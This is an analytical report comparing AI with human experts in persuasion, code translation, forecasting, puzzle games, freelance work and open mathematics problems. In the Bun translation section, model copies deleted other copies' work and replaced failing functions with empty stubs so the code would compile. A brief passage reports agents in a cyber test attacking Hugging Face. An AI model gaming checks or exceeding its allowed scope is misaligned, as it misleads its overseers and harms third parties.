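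When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, most of the effect on opinions had gone. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The AI's lead had shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

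### Translating half a million lines of code

Software work is much easier to divide up than persuasion, which happens one conversation at a time. The largest well-documented example is the translation of Bun from the programming language Zig to Rust. Developers use Bun to run JavaScript, the main programming language of the web, outside a browser. Its creator, Sumner, chose Rust because its compiler (the program that turns source code into something a computer can run) rejects code with many of the memory mistakes that kept making Bun crash. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how copies of an Anthropic model translated all 535,496 lines in 11 days, with Sumner as the only engineer supervising. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

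Sumner works at Anthropic, which owns Bun, and nobody has tested his estimate by having three engineers do the job. But Willison (2026), an independent programmer, confirmed that the Rust version is in use by finding that the copy of Claude Code (Anthropic's coding tool) on his own computer was running on it.

The work ran as about 50 automated loops. In a typical one, a copy of the model translated a file, two others looked for faults in the translation, and a fourth made the corrections. The reviewing copies saw the change but not the reasoning behind it, so they were less likely to repeat the first copy's mistakes. At the busiest times, 64 copies worked at once and produced about 1,300 lines a minute. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that the first full draft took about two days. None of it worked, and the compiler found about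 16,000 errors, which the copies divided among themselves. They then worked through Bun's tests until every one passed.

Sumner's figures suggest that the advantage came largely from running many copies at once. Sixty-four copies working for 11 days did at most 704 days of work, while three engineers would work roughly 750 days in a year. So a single copy running day and night did about as much in a day as one engineer, and working alone it might have taken nearly two years. (Sixty-four was the peak, so each copy was probably somewhat faster than this, and Sumner's estimate for the engineers could easily be off by a factor of two.) A model writes far faster than a person, but most of this one's output seems to have gone into checking and redoing its work. It produced 690 million tokens for a program of about a million lines, or nearly 700 tokens per line of the finished program, when a line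 of code is perhaps ten tokens long.

In Bostrom's terms, this advantage was almost entirely collective rather than one of speed. Hiring 64 engineers wouldn't have reproduced it, because they would have had to learn the code first and each would have cost a salary. The copies cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, or $55,000 for each year of an engineer's work.

Most of the ideas in the finished program were already in the old one. Sumner asked for Rust that looked like translated Zig, with the same structure and behaviour, so that his team could understand it. He also made the decisions that shaped the work. Before any translation began, he spent three hours discussing how each Zig pattern should look in Rust, and then tried the method on only three files.

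He also had to step in when the copies went wrong. Two minutes into the full run, some of them began using commands that set aside or deleted other copies' unfinished work. Later, when told to get the code to compile, they replaced the functions that caused errors with empty ones. Each time, he corrected the instructions for the whole process instead of the code. Without someone like him, the same 64 copies might have produced a program that compiled but did nothing.

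The translation also relied on a very good verifier, Bun's existing tests. They make over a million separate checks, and because they are written in a third language, TypeScript, they could check the new version exactly as they had checked the old one. The tests still missed 19 known faults. One was caused by a line of code that looked the same in both languages, but Rust drops that kind of line from the version that users receive. People had built up the tests over years. A team translating a program without good tests would have to write them first, and would get much less out of having 64 copies.

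A weaker model might not have managed it with more copies. Sumner didn't expect even this model to succeed when he began, which suggests that below some threshold of ability, extra copies would mostly have produced extra errors. But nobody ran the same loops with an older model to check.

### Forecasting

In September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. The Cup is a seasonal contest run by Metaculus, a website where people estimate the chances of future events, and its questions covered topics such as the price of oil and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that hundreds of people and programs entered, and that AIs also came second and fifth.

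The winning program doesn't seem to have needed anything elaborate. Jeffrey Liang built it in under 150 hours and spent a couple of thousand dollars on data and computing. The four startups he beat had raised over $15 million in total. Some startups in the field have models from different companies research parts of a question and then debate the answer. Others buy data that ordinary models can't reach, or score pundits on their past predictions. Hindustan Times considers it unclear whether any of these methods is decisive. Liang's win suggests that most of his program's ability came from language models that anybody can rent, although one season's contest also involves luck.

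Some of the advantage probably came from throughput. The Cup gives the most points to whoever stays closest to the truth for longest, so it rewards entrants who notice news quickly and update every forecast. A program can do that all day. The human entrants were competing for a share of $5,000, and most of them presumably had jobs that limited the time they could spend on forecasting.

Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the startup Preseen, argues more generally for the value of throughput. He thinks AI's judgement is still worse than good human forecasters', but he also thinks judgement matters less than he used to believe. People often rely on judgement because proper analysis would take too long, and an AI can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. Preseen's program read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for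 one question and followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels for another.

This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why AI forecasters were so much worse a year earlier. Metaculus also runs a series of contests between forecasting programs and professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the scores of a team of the best programs against a team of professionals, where zero means a tie. The programs scored −20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 that summer, a gap too small to show which team was better. The 2025 programs could already read far faster than any person, but they lost badly. Either the models became better at judging what they read, or they became better at finding the right things to read, which also depends partly on judgement.

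The same results show that simply adding more programs helps little. Wilson's team of all 274 programs scored −12, far worse than the team of the best ten. Combining forecasts cancels out errors in different directions, but programs built on the same few language models are likely to make the same mistakes, and a large team includes many weak forecasters.

The comparison group matters a great deal in forecasting because forecasters can only be ranked against one another. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that a perfect record means nothing if the questions are about whether the sun will rise. The people who enter the Cup aren't necessarily the best in the world. Against Metaculus's professionals, the programs tied as a team, but four of the ten professionals each beat every program.

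The ranking might also be different for conditional questions, which ask how one event would change the chances of another, such as how an election result would affect the stock market. AI did significantly worse on these when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it about a year ago. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, experts believe AI is still behind the best people at them. Extra reading presumably helps less here, since nobody can look up what would have happened if the other party had won.

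The clearest advantage of AI forecasters is their price. A forecast from a team of top human forecasters can cost over $10,000 and take a week, while the startup FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. Even if both are equally accurate, a company could get a couple of thousand AI forecasts for the price of one human forecast, including forecasts for decisions too minor to justify a week of human work.

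People have made money using AI to predict events. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that Theo Summer, one of Preseen's founders, used AI tools to turn $35 into $1.9 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. That was one of the best returns in the site's history, but it proves less than it seems to, because some trader would have ranked near the top with or without AI. FutureSearch's own account, which started with $100,000, had gained 6% since June.

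### Getting through a computer network

Forecasts are mostly independent of one another, but each step of breaking into a computer network depends on the steps before it. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models on a simulated network that takes 32 steps to get through, or about 20 hours of work for a person.

In a task like this, a success is weak evidence of skill unless we know how many attempts the system had. A system that gets each of the 32 steps right 98% of the time will finish about half of its runs ($0.98^{32} \approx 0.52$). One that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish only about 3%, but it has an even chance of finishing at least once in 20 runs. A person would need 400 hours for 20 runs, while copies of a model can do them all at the same time. On a real network, failed attempts might alert the defenders, so the first system would be considerably more dangerous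 than the second.

The 20 hours also describe the size of the task, so they are a weaker comparison than one with debaters or forecasters who did the same work as the AI. Large groups of agents can cause trouble outside simulations. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that hundreds of OpenAI's agents in a cyber test had attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July.

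### Speed and skill together

Only the persuasion researchers changed the AI's throughput while keeping the model the same, and they could separate speed from skill only within the conversation. The models had already read far more than any debater has. If the slowed-down AI could match world champions partly because it remembered a relevant statistic on every topic, some of its apparent skill at arguing comes from that earlier reading. The other comparisons have this problem too, in addition to the problems listed in the last column of the table.

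| Case | Comparison group | Result | Likely cause of any lead | What the evidence can't separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing opinions on policy | Elite debaters, one at a time | AI 4 to 6 points ahead, level at human pace | Throughput | Longer replies from faster ones |
| Raising donations | Professional canvassers | AI raised about three times as much | Unclear | Volume from better appeals |
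| Translating Bun | Sumner's estimate for three engineers | 11 days instead of a year | Many copies, with good tests and an expert supervisor | The number of copies from the quality of the model |
| Metaculus Cup | Hundreds of entrants of mixed ability | AIs came first, second and fifth | Constant, wide research by better models | Faster research from better judgement |
| Forecasting against professionals | A team of ten | Level | No clear lead | Weaker judgement from the extra research that may make up for it |
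| 32-step simulated network | The time a person would need | Depends on the model and the number of attempts | Unclear | Skill at each step from repeated attempts |

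## Where people still do better, and what explains it

The persuasion researchers slowed the AI down and found out why it was ahead. Similar experiments can help explain why AI does worse than people at other work. If a model does much better once it can keep its notes, poor memory was part of the problem. If it succeeds on some attempts at a task and fails on others, it probably has the concepts it needs but is unreliable. A model that still fails with good notes and plenty of attempts may lack a concept the task requires. People also do better at some jobs because the work requires a body.

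### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is the third version of Chollet's puzzle test and consists of 135 small computer games. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, released it in March 2026. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo the last move. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the games draw only on ideas that people have without schooling, such as objects, symmetry and gravity, and later levels combine what players learned in earlier ones. The grid changes only when the player acts, so quick reactions don't help. The designers also wanted random play to win at most once in 10,000 attempts, except on the introductory levels.

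A system's score on a level depends on how many actions it takes. If people typically need $h$ actions and the system takes $a$, it scores

$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2,$$

with a cap slightly above 100%. Where people need 10 actions, a system that takes 20 scores 25% and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Unfinished levels score nothing, and later levels count for more. Thinking between actions is free.

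ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game finished it. Games had to meet this standard to be included, and the designers reworked those that were too hard. For each level, $h$ is the median among the people who completed it, so those who got stuck don't affect it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI has an obvious interest in a low figure, but if the estimate is roughly right, a model that scores 60% does better than the average tester, though still worse than the ten testers combined.

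### One model, two scores

At the benchmark's release, the best of four leading models, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% on the private games. *ARC-AGI-3* attributed the gap partly to reasoning and partly to weaknesses in exploring, revising hypotheses and planning under uncertainty. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that OpenAI's new model scored 62.7%, and 99.9% in a different harness.

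The two harnesses differ in what the model retains from one action to the next. In the Standard harness, it retains only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own memory features, so the model also retains its private reasoning, and when the record gets too long, it continues from a condensed version. The table gives the scores by reasoning effort, the setting for how much the model reasons before it acts.

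| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

OpenAI had noticed the effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The harness threw away the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again from a list of its past moves and some brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the text passed 175,000 characters. The grid has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell, about 43 pictures of it reach that limit. People take around 50 actions to finish one level of one game, and by then the model could no longer see the start of the level. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from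 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

Many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% on the private games. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that these scores come from different harnesses. In the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% with Sol to 62.7% with Astra.

### Was it memory or concepts?

Astra was the same trained model in both harnesses, so the difference of 37 points can't come from better concepts acquired in training. Longer thinking doesn't explain it either, since Astra scored higher with its memory intact and no reasoning effort than with maximum effort in the Standard harness. Within the Standard harness, Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning as with low reasoning, and memory may explain this too. With no private reasoning, the model may have to put its thinking into its reply, which it can keep,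 whereas it loses any private reasoning after every action.

Memory can't explain everything, though. Sol and Astra both had to rely on notes in the Standard harness, and Astra scored eight times as high. Better notes may explain some of the difference. ARC Prize found Astra's notes unusually precise, written in a shorthand it made up for each game. For example, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" recorded planned changes to two coloured mechanisms. But taking good notes on an unfamiliar game requires working out what matters in it. A player who has discovered that one bar moves another can write that down in one line instead of keeping all 43 pictures. So memory and abstraction are hard to separate here, because a player with a good concept has less to remember.

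Earlier results also suggest more than one cause. Researchers at Duke University built a harness that let a model search its own history with code. It raised Opus 4.6 from 0.0% to 97.1% in one game, but in another the model scored 0.0% with or without it. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that models can read the grids well enough. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues instead that performance depends on perception rather than planning. Its agent cleared 143 of 183 public levels, and on those it took a median of 0.77 times as many actions as the human baseline. This fits ARC Prize's observation that leading models tend to play efficiently once they understand a game. The hard part seems to be understanding the game, whether one calls that perception or abstraction.

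Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient. By its measure, Astra learns a new game from less experience than people do, which is close to what critics said language models couldn't do.

This is less decisive because Chollet's definition divides skill by everything a system already knew and practised, and outsiders don't know what Astra practised on. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that developers had probably trained models on large numbers of puzzles like those in the first two versions, whether deliberately or not. Google's Gemini 3 correctly took the number 3 to mean green, as it does in ARC's puzzles, although nobody had told it the colour code. The designers made the private games different from the public ones to make such preparation harder, but a developer could still generate thousands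 of small games with hidden rules for a model to practise on.

Counting actions also leaves out computation, as Legg and Hutter's formula does. When ARC Prize let Astra run code, it wrote programs to solve mazes and predict guards' movements, then searched for a route before moving. Fast search can therefore explain some of its efficiency, but the model first had to work out the rules accurately enough to search with them. Astra's best run also cost about $340 a game. ARC Prize paid people about $13 per attempt before bonuses, so a panel of ten cost less than half as much.

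ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and most real work has neither.

### Right answers from the wrong rules

A score also doesn't reveal which rule a model used. In *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell tested this by changing the alphabet in letter puzzles. If "f g h" becomes "f g i", then "a b c" would usually become "a b d". But in an invented alphabet where "m" comes after "c", it becomes "a b m". People did about as well with altered alphabets as with the normal one, while the GPT models of the time did much worse. Lewis and Mitchell took this as evidence that the models lacked people's general ability to reason by analogy.

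Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu, who had earlier credited GPT-3 with analogical reasoning, replied within months. They argued that the models had trouble counting positions in an unfamiliar alphabet, not seeing the analogy. When GPT-4 could run code to do the counting, it did about as well as people. This doesn't fully answer Lewis and Mitchell, since people solved the problems without running code.

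In *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (2025), Claas Beger and colleagues, including Mitchell, gave that year's leading models grid puzzles, each built around one simple concept such as "inside" or "above", and asked them to state the rule in words as well as give the answer. When the grids were written out as text, the best models gave about as many correct answers as people. But the models' rules matched the intended concept less often than people's did, and relied more on accidental features of the examples. The program that tried sequences of operations on the falling-cells puzzle had the same weakness, since "down, down" fitted both examples but was the wrong rule.

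With pictures instead of text, the opposite happened. The models got far fewer answers right, although many of their rules were correct, because they often couldn't apply them. So accuracy overstated the models' grasp in text and understated it in pictures. (People who explain their rules can be wrong about them, and models may be too, so the stated rule isn't perfect evidence either.)

The ARC-AGI-3 games partly address this problem. A rule that only happens to work on the first level will probably fail on the fourth, where the designers combine it with others, so Astra must have found rules that kept working over many moves. Those rules could still differ from the ones a person would use.

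### Getting it right every time

Reliability is in a sense the opposite of coverage, because it is the chance that all $k$ attempts are correct rather than at least one. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, this is

$$p^k.$$

A model with a 90% chance of being right on each attempt is almost certain to get at least one of five attempts right, but it gets all five right only 59% of the time. One correct attempt is enough for a mathematician who can check the proofs, but an accountant who has to send out the answer without checking it needs the model to be right every time.

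The newest measurement is for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that, on a set of questions about real spreadsheets and reports, the model answered 62.5% correctly on all five attempts. If the questions were equally hard, the model was right on about 91% of attempts and failed because it was unreliable. But it might instead get the same 62.5% of questions right every time and the rest wrong every time, which would mean it is consistent but lacks some ability. The share of questions it got right at least once would distinguish the two cases, since it would be nearly 100% in the first and 62.5% in the second.

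METR measures reliability by the length of the task. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and run a model on the same tasks. They then fit a curve to the model's success rate, roughly

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $t$ is the time a person needs and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At $t = h$ the model succeeds half the time, so $h$ is its 50% task length. Its 80% task length is $h/4^{1/\beta}$. In METR's first results, from March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% length was about an hour and its 80% length about 15 minutes, which corresponds to $\beta = 1$. These are times for a person, and the model itself may take much more or less.

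On the same curve, a model that succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person 16 hours would succeed 80% of the time on 4-hour tasks, and 99% of the time only on tasks of about 10 minutes. People can give such a model two days' work at once if they can check the result and ask for another attempt, but otherwise they should give it much shorter tasks.

In May 2026, METR estimated that the task length at which an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeds half the time is at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To find the length at which a model's success rate falls to half, METR needs enough tasks that the model usually fails. The length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time is shorter, so METR can keep measuring it for longer as models improve. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos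 models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* describes Anthropic's claim that Claude Fable 5.2 ran more than 1,000 subagents for eight days and produced an operating system that starts on a laptop. That is impressive, but one project doesn't give a success rate, so it can't replace METR's measurement.

### Using a computer

Tests of computer use have models operate ordinary programs by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. In the original OSWorld, released in 2024, people completed about 72% of the tasks and the best model about 12%. OSWorld 2.0 has much longer tasks, and its full completion rate was 20.6% in June 2026.

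Newer scores are much higher, but most of the difference may come from how tasks are scored. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 at about 40 minutes a task, compared with 65.7% at about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither figure is the share of tasks fully completed. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports the newest results, which are 89.3% for that model and 79.5% for GPT-6 Astra on part of OSWorld 2.1, with credit for partly finished tasks.

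If a task has ten parts and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, it scores 90% with partial credit but finishes only 35% of the tasks. Raising the chance per part to 98% would bring full completion to 82%. If this explains the scores, models can already do nearly everything in these tasks, and a modest gain in reliability would make them much more useful. But a model would also get high partial scores if most tasks contained one part it could never do, such as dragging an object to an exact position. Extra attempts would help only if the problem is unreliability.

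### Finishing a paid project

The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI can do whole freelance jobs, such as animations, floor plans and product designs. Human judges compare each result with work a client paid a professional for, and the AI succeeds if its version is at least as good. In late 2025 the best system succeeded on 2.5% of projects. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, reports 15.8% for Fable 5, the best model of July 2026. Anthropic now reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2, about twice the figure for GPT-6 Astra.

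The models still fall short on most projects, but another professional wouldn't score 100% either, because two equally good designers would each lose some comparisons.

The failures have several causes. One project called for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 made a crude 3D model, then used an image generator to produce an attractive picture that wasn't based on the 3D model. Fable 5's engagement ring looked good at first, but closer inspection showed a problem with how it held the stone. Models also tend to overrate their own work. Results improved when a second agent criticised each draft as a demanding client would, which suggests that poor checking, rather than missing skill, caused some of the shortfall.

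AI checking also has limits. The researchers built an automated judge and adjusted it until its pass rate for older models matched that of human judges. It then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people had passed 6.25%. Even if it passed every project that people did, only about a third of the projects it accepted were good enough, and it accepted about 12% of the bad ones. The Center for AI Safety says that judging a design properly requires inspecting it in professional software, which is what the models are worst at. Making a hundred versions of the bathroom would therefore help very little if an AI had to choose between them.

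METR's task lengths may not apply outside software. In the same projects, the models were no less successful when the work had taken professionals longer. They could finish in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly. If the models failed only because of occasional slips, they would fail more often on longer projects. Their failure to transcribe music looks more like a missing skill, perhaps of perception.

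### Learning on the job

A new employee gets better over months, but a language model's weights normally stay fixed while it works, so it carries over only what is in its context window or its notes. Patel, who interviewed Deutsch, argued in 2025 that this limitation was the main thing holding AI back. He compared it to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and giving the next one written instructions. However good the instructions were, no student would play well at the first attempt.

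The Standard harness in ARC-AGI-3 is close to this arrangement, since the model loses its reasoning after every action and has to continue from notes. Astra still scored 62.7%. But people finish these games in about eight minutes, and the rules, such as which bar moves which, are easy to write down. A saxophonist can't write down how to hold her lips. Much of what people learn at work, such as which client is bluffing, is probably somewhere in between.

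The amount of material is also a problem. Someone who read 238 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would read about 29 million words, enough to fill a million-token context window 38 times. A model doing the job would have to rely on summaries, which may leave out something that matters later. Developers can also retrain a model on records of its work, which takes longer but benefits every copy.

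This is mainly a shortfall of memory, and better concepts would help only by making the notes shorter. It is also the hardest shortfall to measure, because testing how well a system learns over six months takes six months.

### Physical work

The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests, but very hard to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement. One explanation is that computers have no bodies to learn with. Another is that controlling a body is itself a difficult mental task, and people underestimate it because they do it without thinking.

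Simulated robots help to separate these explanations because every model gets the same body, so any improvement in score must come from better control. On RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%, compared with 27.6% for Fable 5.1 and 29.8% for GPT-6 Astra. According to Hindustan Times, Fable 5.2 also beat most AI systems built specifically to control robots. Anthropic ran this test itself, however. A simulation also leaves out much of what makes physical work hard, such as worn joints, slippery objects and people walking past, so a good score doesn't show that a model could do a job like fixing a sink.

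### How quickly the gaps closed

Unfamiliar games are the clearest case of a gap that closed within a year of people citing it as fundamental. In March 2026 they were the only test of general agentic intelligence ARC Prize knew of that AI hadn't mastered, and by September Astra had a nearly perfect score when it could keep its memory. The gap on altered alphabets closed as quickly, if models are allowed to run code. The share of freelance projects AI could complete rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year, which still leaves most of them undone. Computer use has improved too, though partial scores make it hard to tell by how much. Nobody has shown that models can learn a job over months, or do most physical work outside a simulation.

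*ARC-AGI-3* suggests why some gaps close faster than others. It says that current reasoning models can automate a field if their training covered the necessary knowledge and a program can check exactly whether an answer is right. A game shows immediately when a level is complete, so a developer can let a model practise millions of times, but judging a floor plan takes a person with the right software. A handful of tests can't establish this as a rule, and freelance projects may simply be harder than games. If the explanation is correct, people will keep their lead longest in work that takes months or a lot of money to evaluate, whatever concepts it requires.

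## Whether quantity produces new ideas in mathematics and research

If people keep their lead over AI longest in work that is hard to evaluate, they should lose it early in mathematics, because a computer can check a proof far faster than anyone can find one. Fast checking also makes mathematics the best field for testing whether many attempts can produce a new idea or only more results from the ideas a system already has.

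### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a programming language in which every step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic. A small part of Lean, the kernel, checks each proof. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that versions of the kernel exist in several programming languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. Lean's checking is about as close as anyone has come to a verifier that accepts no wrong answers, so a proof that passes is equally trustworthy whether it took one attempt or a million.

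Lean's guarantee covers only the exact statement someone typed in. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom mention a problem in which the word "density" has three reasonable meanings. An AI agent proved the claim for one meaning and disproved it for another, and the third is still open. Lean accepted both results, but a person had to say what each one settled.

Checking can also take a lot of work to set up. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart. The proof was 18 pages, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof relied on a deep result that nobody had yet added to Lean's library. Lean also doesn't show whether a proof is interesting or contains anything new.

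### Sixty-eight open problems

Erdős posed many hundreds of problems, and Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, keeps a catalogue of them. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test built from 68 of these problems that were still open in August 2026. Bloom chose them for importance and difficulty, and a human solution to any of them would have to merit publication in a high-level journal. He had previously criticised people for measuring AI by his catalogue, because many of the problems AI had solved were obscure and needed only small changes to well-known techniques.

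Five models each had one attempt at each problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours and no human help. GPT-6 Astra solved two, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Epoch then made further attempts with Astra, mostly with larger budgets, which brought the model's total to five. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for Astra's original run.

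| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | Unsolved | 0 of 172 | |

Spending eleven times as much produced two and a half times as many solutions. Some of the money went on solving the same problems again, so a better-planned search would have done better, though the last row suggests not much better. If each attempt at the 56 unsolved problems had had a one-in-three chance of success, as attempts at problems 548 and 571 seem to have had, Astra would have solved nearly 40 of them. All 172 attempts failed, so if the chance was the same for every problem, it is unlikely to have been above 2%.

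The results can't show whether Astra's chance of solving a given problem on each attempt was 1% or zero. At 1%, it would need about 70 attempts for a 50% chance of solving the problem. Attempts cost a little over $1,000 each on average, so 70 would cost perhaps $80,000, a low price for a famous theorem.

The gap between the models is more informative. Astra solved problems 74 and 126 in all ten of its attempts, while the other four models failed all eight of theirs. If each of those eight attempts had even a 50% chance of success, all of them would fail only once in 256 times. They also didn't lack processing. Astra's tokens cost about twice as much as Sol's, so Sol's $300 bought more than twice the tokens that Astra used on either problem in the original run.

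Some of this difference may come from having to write the proofs in Lean rather than from the models' ideas. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that a model could find a correct argument but run out of money while translating it into Lean.

Giving the models more to read doesn't seem to have helped much either. Each had an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. In a related test on other open conjectures, a model solved as many without this library as with it. The training data probably already included many of the papers, so this is weak evidence that reading doesn't help in general, but it suggests that more searching through the literature wouldn't have prevented the models' failures.

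Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had solutions by 29 October. Many of these came from a single OpenAI release of work by a newer model. So Astra's successor solved some problems that Astra had repeatedly failed to solve.

### What the solutions look like

Problem 548 is the easiest to explain. A graph is a set of points with lines joining some of them, and a tree is a connected graph with no loops. In 1962 Erdős and Sós conjectured that a graph with $n$ points and more than $(k-2)n/2$ lines must contain every tree with $k$ points. For example, the only tree with three points is two lines that share a point. When $k=3$ and $n=10$, the formula gives five lines. Ten points can be joined by five lines with no two sharing a point, but a sixth line must share a point with one of the others.

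Astra's proof puts the points of the graph in a list, in every possible order, and counts how many lines join the first point in the list to a later one. Added up over all the orders, a graph with $m$ lines gives $2m(n-1)!$, where $(n-1)!$ is the number of ways to order $n-1$ points. Astra then shows that if some tree is missing from the graph, the total cannot be more than $(k-2)n!$. Therefore

$$2m(n-1)! \le (k-2)\,n!, \quad \text{which simplifies to} \quad m \le \frac{(k-2)n}{2}.$$

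A graph with more lines than this can't be missing any tree, which is what Erdős and Sós conjectured.

Bloom calls the proof surprisingly short and elegant. Mathematics students learn both of its main techniques, which are counting the same thing in two ways and building up from smaller cases. The new part is the choice of what to count, which people had missed for 64 years. Whether this is a new idea or a new use of an old one seems partly a matter of taste.

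Problem 1 dates from 1931. It concerns how small the largest number can be in a set of whole numbers in which no two selections have the same total. The sets 1, 2, 4, 8 and 3, 5, 6, 7 both work, but the second has a smaller largest number. Doubling gives a set of $n$ numbers whose largest is half of $2^n$, and the best construction before Astra's reduced this to about 22% of $2^n$. Erdős conjectured that the largest number could not go below some fixed positive percentage of $2^n$, and Astra disproved this.

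Astra, the AI, found a proof that constructs a sequence of matrices with special properties. While trying to understand it, Bloom restated it in terms of lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, and found this more natural. This human restatement may be the better way to think about the proof.

Repeated attempts also produced some variety. Problem 126 concerns how many different primes must divide the sums of pairs of numbers from a set of size $n$. In 1934 Erdős and Paul Turán proved that the answer grows at least as fast as $\log n$. Astra's four proofs contain three different arguments, which raise this lower bound to $n^{1/8}$, $n^{1/3}$ and $n^{1/2}$. For a set of $10^{24}$ numbers, ignoring constant factors, the old result guarantees about 55 primes, and the new ones guarantee a thousand, a hundred million and a trillion. Stopping at the first correct proof might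 have left only the weakest of the three. The extra attempts improved the result here, but only because the model could already solve the problem.

Astra also cannot have found these arguments by trying every possibility. The library alone contains about 113 billion pairs of papers, and Astra's successful attempts on problems 74 and 126 took between 5 and 19 hours. It must have had some way of skipping nearly all the candidates, like a person who sees at once that the cells in a puzzle are falling.

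### Ten thousand agents

The largest documented use of quantity on one mathematical problem is OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, one of which asks whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly always stays smooth. The alternative is a singularity, where the speed in the equations grows without limit in a finite time.

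OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says that a group of about 10,000 agents found a singularity about 88 hours after the first agents started. The agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens, roughly 40 times as much text as a person could read in sixty years at eight hours a day. GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to put the proof into Lean. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI estimated the computing cost at several million dollars.

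Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that the agents relied heavily on a method that two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, developed while most of the field was using computer simulations. The method adds together infinitely many layers of fluid motion. Each layer behaves well by itself, but the sum has a singularity. The outside forces pushing the layers could add up to something too rough for the prize's rules, but the AI found a way to keep the total force smooth.

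That step is hard, and experts had been trying to take it. But the method is a better candidate for a new concept, and people devised it. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

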